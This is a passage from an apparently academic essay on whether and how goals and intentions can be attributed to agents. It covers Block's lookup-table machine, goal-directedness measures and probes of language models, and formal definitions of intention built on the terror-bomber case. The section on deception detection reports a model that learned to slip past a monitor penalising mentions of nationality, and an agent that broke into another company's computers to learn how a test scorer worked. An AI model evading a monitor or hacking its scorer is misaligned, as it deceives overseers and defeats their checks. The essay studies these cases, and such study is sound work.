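However, Davidson's argument doesn't show that a goal is a single state in someone's head. In 1963 he thought that the phrase "the intention with which he did it" didn't refer to a state, and that only the belief and the attitude caused the action. He later thought that intending was the basic notion. He had also hoped to say exactly which causes make an action intentional, but concluded that he couldn't do so without using the notion of intention. So his theory places goals among the causes of action but doesn't give us a way to recognise them.

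### A machine with all the answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that behaves exactly like a thinker but doesn't think. Its programmers list every conversation two people could type in an hour, keeping only those where everything one side says is sensible. The list is enormous but finite. The programmers might decide what counts as sensible by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

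When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Whatever the person types, the machine has a sensible answer. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

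He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but we can't judge his own ability from his moves.

Block claims only that *some* ways of producing intelligent behaviour don't count as intelligent. He accepts that a thinker could work differently from us. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films that we enjoyed, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked differently. He also denies that his argument applies to every designed machine. If programmers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is.

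A robot mouse could work the same way, using a table that lists every sequence of sights and bumps it might have in a week and the move a cheese-seeking mouse would make after each one. If we moved the cheese, the robot would follow it. If we iced the floor, it would slip for a while and then start to aim the other way, as a real mouse would. It would pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, and MEG, the measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour, would give it the same score as the real mouse.

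### Why behaviour might be enough

Someone could object that nobody could build Block's machine, but this shows only that behaviour is excellent *evidence* of thought, which Block could accept. If a person could choose between only 100 remarks at each of 40 turns, the programmers would need answers for 10^80 conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. So in practice, anything that talks like a thinker isn't using a table.

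A better reply is that the example is less convincing for goals than for intelligence. We say that a torpedo is trying to hit a ship without supposing that it thinks. The robot mouse gets to the cheese by whatever route is open, and "it's after the cheese" is a far shorter way to predict its movements than the table. By the standard of Dennett's *Real Patterns*, the mouse's pursuit of the cheese is a real pattern in its behaviour, even though nothing in the table resembles a desire for cheese.

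In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) follow Dennett in holding that an explicit inner representation might be sufficient for having a belief but isn't necessary. For example, a chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Its opponent can learn to expect these attacks. Yet the program may have no representation of a discovered attack, because it finds each one through a separate search of possible moves.

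This doesn't help with the nephews, since the same predictions work for both of them. A defender of the view can reply that there is no further fact about which motive moved them, as Dennett said about Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella. That seems wrong if one motive produced the visit while the other was present but inactive. The reply is more plausible for the robot mouse, which has no rival motive.

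If goals are inner states, a thorough search that finds no goal inside a system is good evidence that it has none, but the system may still have one if goals are patterns in behaviour.

### Early searches inside networks

Researchers can read and change every number inside an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made an early attempt to train classifiers to recognise goal-directed policies.

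They generated policies by three methods. One was to choose a policy at random. Another was to choose a reward function at random and find a policy that did nearly as well as possible by it. They also did this with *sparse* reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations, so that a successful policy has to look further ahead. They then scored a policy by comparing how likely two of these methods were to produce it:

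G(π) = P(π | more goal-directed method) / P(π | less goal-directed method)

If both methods are equally common, the policy's score is the odds that it came from the more goal-directed one. If a classifier puts the probability that it did at 0.8, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

One experiment used 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. Half were paired with a near-optimal policy and the rest with a random one. The most useful clue for telling the two kinds of policy apart was whether a policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Goal-directed policies tended not to. This makes sense when rewards are scattered at random, but a sentry whose goal was to stay at his post would look aimless by this measure.

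Xu and Rivera also worked with *language models*, which are neural networks trained to predict text. They trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B further on mathematics problems. One copy got feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) in each solution, and another got feedback on a single token chosen at random. They then trained a classifier to distinguish such copies by their *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. When they tested it on copies trained on other problems, it rated the one-token copy as the most sparsely trained, followed by a ten-token copy and then the copy with feedback on every token.

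Xu and Rivera called these results preliminary. The classifier detected how much feedback a model had received, and inferring goals from that relies on an analogy with sparse rewards. But a model that gets feedback on one word in a solution isn't necessarily any more intent on solving the problem.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this kind of search can work. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two groups of points. They then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its *weights*, the numbers it had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode their goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal.

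But running each network on a few test points would presumably have revealed its task, so the weights contained that information in some form. The classifiers had no way to extract it. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points has a goal.

Their other objection applies to any attempt to find goals in an agent's inner states. A mouse looking for cheese may represent it only as something yellow, in which case we couldn't learn from its brain alone that its goal was cheese. They also cite a study in which mice's brains tracked the animals' progress through a task, which they could do without representing the goal itself.

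### What a model does and what it could do

A mouse that fails to get the cheese may not want it, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

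Here E[R] is the model's average performance, E[R₀] is the average it would get by acting at random, and E[R*] is the best average it could get with the abilities it has. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's average 16.5 cm, and it could average 17 cm by using its abilities fully, then GD is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that always uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

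The tasks involved three, four or five imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%. To find out how well a model *could* do, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate one block's height. They then simulated 10,000 towers in which it made similar errors and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

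In another task, a model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. A harder version required it to build the towers step by step, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the one it chose and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all these difficulties.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each combination of task and number of blocks 30 times. Most models didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though both seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks.

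Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poor towers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than it could have.

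The results depend on the assumption that a model tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how far the models pursued the goal in their instructions. Developers may have trained them to keep their answers short, in which case a model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing *that* goal quite successfully. A person who does a careless job because he wants to get home isn't short of goals. So a low score shows that a model's behaviour doesn't fit the goal we gave it very well, but not whether it has some other goal. (The models are also old by now, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because they kept inventing the results of their own actions.)

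### A map inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through square grids towards a goal square. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

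The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

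They then looked for a map of the grid in the model's activations by training a small network, called a *probe*, to predict what was in each square. It was right about 70% of the time, and its predicted positions for the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations did much worse, with 39% accuracy compared with 76% on grids 11 squares wide.

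This let them test whether moves that were mistakes in the real grid made sense on the model's own map. The table gives averages over all grid sizes.

| Density of walls | Moves that were optimal in the real grid | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes in the real grid that were optimal on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | (no mistakes) |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
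| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from an imprecise representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. The same distinction applies to the man who drank poison, whose action made sense given what he believed.

However, some mistakes would look sensible on any map. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so about half of the mistakes could look sensible even on an unrelated map. In a maze with only one route, about a quarter would. The figures in the table are well above these levels for grids with few walls, but not for mazes. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the probe's map, which suggests that the probe missed some of what the model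 was using.

Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned about the grid and 66.5% of the time afterwards. But it predicted the first five moves better before the reasoning, when it got all five right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a rough long-range plan to choosing the next step.

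Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting because of it applies here too. The probes show that the model contains information about the goal, but the model might not be acting on that information. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. When they did this in a single layer, at the points where the probes had found the map, the model's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. Replacing everything the model computes about the grid is much like showing it another grid, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of an inner goal.

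Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a test succeeded, showing that a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello had a representation of the board that affected its predictions. But even if they had found that the map guided their own model's moves, the map would have been closer to a belief than to a desire, because a model trying to avoid the goal square would also need to know where that square was.

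### Why intentions are hard to attribute to language models

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked how to test a detector for deliberate deception in AI systems. To test one, we need examples in which we already know whether a model is trying to deceive someone, and they argue that we don't have them.

We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer what it believes from what it does. But we may not know what a language model believes or what it wants, if it wants anything.

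A language model's apparent beliefs also change with the instructions it receives. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another model, and then found it very hard to get the model to give up this identity. They also gave it more dramatic roles from a published test of honesty, such as a Secret Service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. When they told it that it could stop roleplaying, it almost always went back to being Gemini. They suggest that the Qwen instruction changed what the model believed about itself, so it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen, but that it may have treated the Secret Service agent as a character in a story and written the agent's lies as an author would, without trying to deceive anyone.

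Even outside a story, a deceptive act may be just a habit. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without realising that its owner thinks it needs the toilet. If the dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to get past the monitor, or just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but say that finding out would take further experiments.

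Another difficulty is that a model in a conversation only produces text. If a man says that a safe is empty and then goes back to open it, his action shows that he didn't believe what he said. If a model says one thing and later says the opposite, it's not clear which statement we should take as its belief. We have more evidence when models run programs or use other tools, although there may also be more possible explanations for what they do.

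Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and some write that they intend to deceive. Smith and colleagues regard this as good evidence of intent in current models, which struggle to carry out a complicated deception without writing it down. But the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, and later models may need it less.

An AI agent's written reasoning may be honest and still not reveal its motive. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, and writes only that it wants to find out how the test's scorer works, not that it wants to steal the answers. It may still want to understand the scorer only to get a higher score.

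## Telling intended effects from side effects

In a thought experiment that the philosopher Michael Bratman made famous in 1987, Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber both drop bombs to weaken the enemy. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes the passage. Terror Bomber bombs a school to terrorise the population by killing the children. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also kill the children in the school next door. Both may be certain that the same children will die, but most people would say that only Terror Bomber intends their deaths.

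This distinction matters in ethics because of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect is sometimes permissible when causing the same harm as a means would not be (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). Someone who rejects that moral claim may still want to know what makes the deaths part of one man's aim and not the other's.

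### Would he still have done it?

Suppose the children were going to die whatever the bombers did. Strategic Bomber would still fly, because the plant would still be standing, but Terror Bomber would stay at home. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turned this idea into a definition of intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018).

They start from the agent's probabilities over causal models and the agent's utility function. They also choose a *reference set*, REF(a), of other actions to compare with the agent's action a. By doing a, the agent intends to affect the variables O if O is all or part of some set O′ that meets two conditions:

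1. For some action a′ in REF(a), EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O′ as a would have made it).
2. No smaller set contained in O′ meets condition 1.

EU is expected utility. In the first condition, we imagine the agent doing something else while the variables in O′ still turn out as they would have under a. If that is at least as good for the agent as choosing a, then the effect on O′ was reason enough to choose a.

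Suppose both bombers assign a value of 10 to weakening the enemy, −3 to the children's deaths and −1 to the flight. Bombing is worth 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 to each bomber, and staying at home is worth 0. Strategic Bomber believes losing the plant will weaken the enemy, while Terror Bomber believes the children's deaths will. The table shows what staying at home would be worth if some of the effects of bombing happened anyway.

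| What happens anyway | Strategic Bomber | Terror Bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The children die | −3 | 7 |
| The plant blows up | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 7 |

Any value of 6 or more meets the first condition. Terror Bomber therefore intends the deaths, although he regrets them. For Strategic Bomber, the plant meets the first condition by itself, but the deaths don't. The plant and the deaths together also meet it, but the second condition rules out that pair because the plant alone is enough. Without the second condition, we could add any side effect to the real aim and call it intended.

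The definition allows for sets of effects because people can have several reasons for an action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and who would get 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, the man would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing the deaths one at a time would suggest that he intended neither. But if both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant it, so he intends both.

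### Compared with what?

Which effects an agent intends can depend on the reference set. In another of their examples, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, or one that pays the same and pleases his parents. He values the money at 5, impressing her at 3, pleasing them at 2 and working at -1. He takes the first job, which has a total value of 7. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

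That seems reasonable, because "why did he take that job?" can be either question. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also suggest including what society regards as the moral choice. Their example is a man who saves one person when he could have saved two others by ruining his new shoes. If we compare his action only with doing nothing, he intends to save a life, but if we also compare it with saving the two, he also intends to keep his shoes clean.

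His intentions then depend partly on other people's moral standards. Ordinary judgements seem to work this way too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. This dependence on moral standards is a drawback for anyone who hoped to find an agent's aims from causes and effects alone, even if it reflects how people use the word "intentionally".

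### From variables to outcomes

A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails, he didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a particular outcome only if he thinks it is possible and at least as good as any other outcome he thinks possible.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that an agent may be unable to influence the best outcome, and may have acted to bring about a lesser one. In their example, a program recommends videos and gets a reward when the user watches. It would do best if the user fell asleep with the app running, but it can't cause that. By the earlier definition, the program intends the "watching" that happens while the user sleeps, but not the watching it causes by showing addictive videos.

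Their own definition uses *settings*. A setting is one way that all the chance factors could turn out, so the policy and the setting together determine everything that happens. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of O in setting e if:

1. O is all or part of a set Y, each variable in Y has its own set of settings, and e is among the settings for every variable in O.
2. For some policy π̂ in the reference set, E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with each variable in Y as π would make it in its settings].
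3. No smaller Y, and no smaller sets of settings, satisfy condition 2.

Suppose the surgeon's patient would survive the operation in 30% of settings and would die without it in all of them. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, operating is worth 0.3. Not operating would be worth the same if the patient survived without the operation in exactly that 30% of settings. In the other 70%, the patient dies either way, so the third condition excludes those settings. The surgeon therefore intentionally causes survival when the patient survives, and never intentionally causes death.

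### What follows from the definition

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome *in the agent's own model*. The man who dances to bring rain can intend rain because, in his model, the dancing causes it.

They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. For any graph with such a chain, some choice of probabilities and utilities makes the outcome intentional. So the graph alone can rule out an intention but can't establish one. Strategic Bomber's graph has an arrow from the deaths to his utility, because he regrets them, so we need the probabilities and utilities to see that he doesn't intend them.

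The same condition on the graph applies to an *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has if controlling a variable separately would change how well its best policy does. But an agent can have this incentive without intending the outcome. Strategic Bomber doesn't intend the children's deaths, but he has an incentive to control whether they die because he would gain 3 if he could destroy the plant without killing them.

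A second version of the definition doesn't use utilities. An agent *behaviourally* intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we guarantee that outcome. As before, the sets of variables and settings must be as small as possible. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to such changes and takes the alternative whenever its usual policy is no better.

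### A coin, a banana and an explosive

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version of their definition of intention to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Earlier researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was placed directly in front of it, the program kept going to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its policy. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the definition it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues say it isn't feasible to check every possible combination of outcomes, as the definition requires.

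Ward and colleagues also tried their definition of intention on the language model GPT-4. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the question also mentioned that an ambulance was coming, GPT-4 advised him to take the aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to get medical help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

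A third test went less well. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

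Either way, the extra sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. The other tests on GPT-4 have the same problem. We can tell the model that an ambulance is on its way, but we can't make one come, and the model's answer may change for some other reason.

### Hitting without killing

Terror Bomber doesn't strictly need the children to die. His plan would work equally well if the population only believed, until the war ended, that the children were dead. So perhaps he intends to make them *seem* dead, and their deaths are a side effect. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*.

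The formal definitions don't solve the problem of telling intended effects from side effects. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only a variable for his death, and the death stops the trolley, that person intends to kill him. They think the second model is right for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. That is a sensible rule, but it makes intention depend on what the agent can imagine. A bomber's ability to imagine the explosion killing no one shouldn't be enough to make the deaths a side effect.

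Warren Quinn's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, avoids this problem for moral purposes. He asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to achieve his purpose through their involvement. Terror Bomber does, whether or not he needs the children dead, and Strategic Bomber doesn't. But this test replaces the question of whether Terror Bomber intends the deaths rather than answering it.

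The definition can also fail to count an effect as intended when a means to it guarantees it. Suppose a student values good grades at 10 and a job at 10, good grades will get her the job, and studying has a value of -1. Studying is then worth 19 in total. If she were going to get good grades anyway, she would get the job too, so not studying would be worth 20. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to remove her reason to study, so the second condition rules out adding the job. By the definition she doesn't intend to get a job, although she values it as much as the grades. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that her grades give her. Guaranteeing that feeling doesn't guarantee the job, so she now intends both.

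### A second plane

Suppose that if Terror Bomber turns back, a second plane will bomb the school, provided its engine works. The probability of that is one half. Turning back is worth 7 to him if the engine works, because the children die and he saves himself the flight, and 0 if it fails. Its expected value is 3.5, so he bombs the school himself, which is worth 6.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome in a setting where every policy would have led to it. Here, guaranteeing the deaths only in the settings where the engine fails would make turning back worth 7, so the third condition removes all other settings. If the engine would have worked, Terror Bomber doesn't intentionally cause the deaths, even though he bombs the school and the children die as he planned.

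That result seems wrong. He causes the deaths under the definition of causation both papers use, because it lets us hold fixed the fact that the second plane never bombed the school, so a lack of causation doesn't explain the result. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, which doesn't select settings, he intends the deaths whether or not the engine works.

Ward and colleagues had a good reason for the restriction. They describe a spy who sends false signals to lead submarines into minefields. If a signal doesn't arrive and a submarine enters a minefield by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause that. But the spy's signal played no part in the outcome, whereas Terror Bomber's bombs killed the children. It might be better to require the agent's action to be a cause of the outcome than to require the outcome to depend on the action.

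### The climber who lets go

Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement that they gave him a reason to make, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

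The formal definitions handle some deviant cases easily. In one of Chisholm's examples, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him gets so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The driver didn't believe the pedestrian was his uncle, so he saw no advantage in hitting him. The climber's case is harder, because he knows what letting go will do and wants the result.

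Suppose the climber's own safety is worth 10 to him and his companion's death −4. Letting go is then worth 6 and holding on is worth 0. If we treat these as his two options, the definition implies that he intends to save himself by letting go, which is the wrong answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that an agent intends an action only if he has at least one alternative, and that by the time the climber let go he had none. This gives the right answer, but before we can apply the definition we have to decide whether he had a choice, which is most of what we wanted to know.

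The behavioural version also misclassifies the climber. If his companion had found a foothold a moment earlier, the thought of dropping him would never have arisen and the climber would have held on. So guaranteeing the climber's safety changes his behaviour, just as it would for a man who had decided to let go. We could tell the two apart by running the rope through a clamp that releases only when the climber presses a catch. A man who had decided to drop his companion would press it. The unnerved climber's hands would still go slack, but that would not release the rope.

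This fits the proposal in Kissine's *Direction of Fit* (2007) that an intention has to cause its effect through a series of smaller acts that monitor progress and make adjustments. Someone who intends to drink a beer hasn't carried out his intention if ropes and pulleys move his arms for him, even if the movements look the same. McDonnell's *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* argues instead that well-known deviant chains violate Stephen Yablo's principle that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, including what the effect needed and no more. Any equally upsetting thought would have loosened the climber's grip, so the thought didn't have to be about dropping the man.

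### Whose utilities?

Suppose Strategic Bomber secretly likes the idea of the children dying, and gives it +3 instead of −3. Bombing is now worth 12. Staying at home would be worth 10 if the plant blew up anyway, 3 if the children died anyway and 13 if both happened, so it beats bombing only if both happen. He therefore intends both, although he flies the same raid with the same beliefs about its effects. The deaths changed from a side effect to an aim only because we changed the utilities. The definition doesn't determine which utilities are his, so we can use it to sort an agent's effects only if we already know the agent's goals.

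The behavioural version doesn't need the utilities, but it assumes an agent that pursues some utility function almost perfectly and understands every change we make. It also doesn't separate ends from means. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee, and that intends to get the beans, work the machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before it has finished. All of these are intentional by either version, and we would have to know what the robot wanted to say that it did the rest for the sake of the coffee. (Working out utilities from behaviour is a separate problem.)

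### The bombers on the other accounts

Stalnaker's account doesn't exclude foreseen side effects, so as it stands it can't distinguish between the bombers. But it could borrow the test of whether an agent would still act if the effect were going to happen anyway. The woman who drives to work would still drive even if the same petrol were going to burn without her, so burning it is a side effect.

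Accounts based on prediction need more than one raid to tell an intended effect from a side effect. Suppose the plant and the school are each equally likely to be on the east or west bank of a river, independently, and a pilot can bomb only one bank. If he always bombs the bank with the plant, his MEG score is 0.69 for hitting the plant and zero for hitting the school. If the two buildings are always together, he scores 0.69 for both. Demski's observer, Alice, has the same difficulty. If she wanted the children dead, she would copy Strategic Bomber's raid, so she has to endorse him as trying to kill them until she sees him choose between separate targets.

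More strangely, Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels the children's deaths a utility for Strategic Bomber, who would stay at home if the raid would kill enough children, just as it labels the cheese a utility for a mouse that hates cheese. It doesn't label the deaths a utility for Terror Bomber if he doesn't care about the children at all, because their deaths are then only a means for him.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure does not distinguish the intended effect from the side effect, since neither helps the pilot survive. An account based on selection would go by which effects explain why such raids continued, regardless of what the pilot intended.

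If goals are inner states, we can tell the bombers apart even when their beliefs and utilities match. Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, asks why Terror Bomber sets out to kill the children if he and Strategic Bomber agree about what causes what. Suppose both think that either the loss of the plant or the loss of the children would be enough to weaken the enemy. With the original utilities, staying at home would be worth 10 to either man if the plant blew up anyway, and 7 if the children died anyway. Each man then intends both effects by both formal definitions, even though one may have planned his raid around the school and the other around the plant.

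Bratman can say that the two pilots differ in their plans. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he rejects the view that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs, because people settle on plans in advance. A pilot who plans to kill the children has to find out when the school is open, while one who plans to destroy the plant doesn't need to, even if he thinks the deaths would help.

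## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

We need to know how much an agent values each outcome before we can separate its aims from its side effects. If Strategic Bomber won't tell us, we have to work it out from what he does, but his behaviour will fit several combinations of goals and beliefs equally well. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. We had to invent a story about a man who wanted his umbrella to soak him, but there is also a recipe that produces a goal for any behaviour.

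### A reward for doing whatever it does

Consider a system that never acts at random, so that its policy π gives exactly one action π(s) for each observation s. We can write a utility function that rewards it for following that policy:

U(s, d) = 1 if d = π(s), and 0 otherwise

The system gets 1 every time, and a system with any other policy would sometimes get 0, so π is the only optimal policy for this utility function. If a mouse always goes left, a utility function built this way makes going left its goal. If it goes left on Mondays and right on every other day, its goal is to do exactly that. So we learn nothing about such a system from the fact that it maximises *some* utility function.

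This is a problem for MEG when we don't know which utility function to test. For example, we might suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take a class of utility functions and use the one that best predicts the system's behaviour, as they did in CliffWorld. If the class includes functions of the action itself, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

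Policies that involve chance fare no better. Suppose the utility of an action is log π(d | s), the log of the probability that the system takes it. With a rationality parameter of 1, MEG's formula for a single decision then predicts

exp(log π(d | s)) / Σ_d′ exp(log π(d′ | s)) = π(d | s)

which is the system's own policy. No prediction could be more accurate, so the score is log n minus the entropy of the policy, where n is the number of actions. In other words, it measures only how regular the behaviour is. A mouse that goes left 80% of the time without looking scores 0.19, the same as one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

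The mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scored zero only because we required the utility to depend on getting the cheese. If we let the utility depend on the mouse's position instead, the mouse scores 0.69 for wanting to be on the left. Perhaps it does want to be there, but we had to decide whether to count that as a possible goal before measuring.

### A world to suit the behaviour

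The recipe above varies only the goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) also vary the system's beliefs in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist studying a robot that somebody else designed for a purpose she may not know. She knows how the robot would respond to any sequence of sensor readings, and she wants to find every goal it could be pursuing perfectly.

She describes each possibility as a *teleo-environment*, which is an imagined world with a success signal added. The world determines, perhaps with some randomness, what the robot senses after each action. At each step, success either occurs or doesn't, and the robot can't observe which. Its supposed goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. If no other policy would do better in that world than the robot's, the theorist may say that the robot believes it is in that world and is trying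 to succeed.

The imagined world needn't resemble the real one. For the man who dances to bring rain, we can choose a world in which dancing usually works and rain counts as success.

Every system has at least one description of this kind. In a world where success is impossible, all policies are equally good, so the robot's policy is among the best. For a deterministic robot, we can find a more informative world, in which each step brings some chance of success until the robot first departs from its actual policy, after which success is impossible. That policy is then the only optimal one.

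McGregor and colleagues prove that only deterministic policies can be uniquely best in this way. Suppose a mouse tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right. Its chance of success is the average of the chances of a mouse that always goes left and one that always goes right. If one of those two does better than the other, it also does better than the coin-tossing mouse, and if they do equally well, all three do. So tossing the coin can't be uniquely best.

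The result depends on letting the agent use any policy. In a classic puzzle, an absent-minded driver has to turn off at the second of two junctions, but they look identical and he can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns, he leaves too early, and if he never turns, he misses his exit. Turning with probability one half gets him home a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do without memory. So a random policy can be uniquely best among those available to an agent that forgets.

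The same policy can be uniquely optimal, meaning the only best policy, for many different teleo-environments. This ambiguity is much worse than the one in classical decision theory. As Levine explains, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, a utility function represents them, and it is unique except for its scale and zero point. Their theorem starts from the preferences, whereas McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour alone, and the teleo-environments that fit one robot can be very different.

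In their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues say that their work casts doubt on the hope of identifying agents by some distinctive behaviour, and they give Orseau and colleagues' test as an example of that approach. Orseau and colleagues can partly answer this, because their prior gives contrived goals very little weight. But then much of the separation between agents and devices comes from the prior.

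### Acting as if it hasn't worked yet

The beliefs we attribute to a system should also change sensibly as it learns. McGregor and colleagues found that the natural method, updating by Bayes' rule on what the system has sensed and done, can go wrong.

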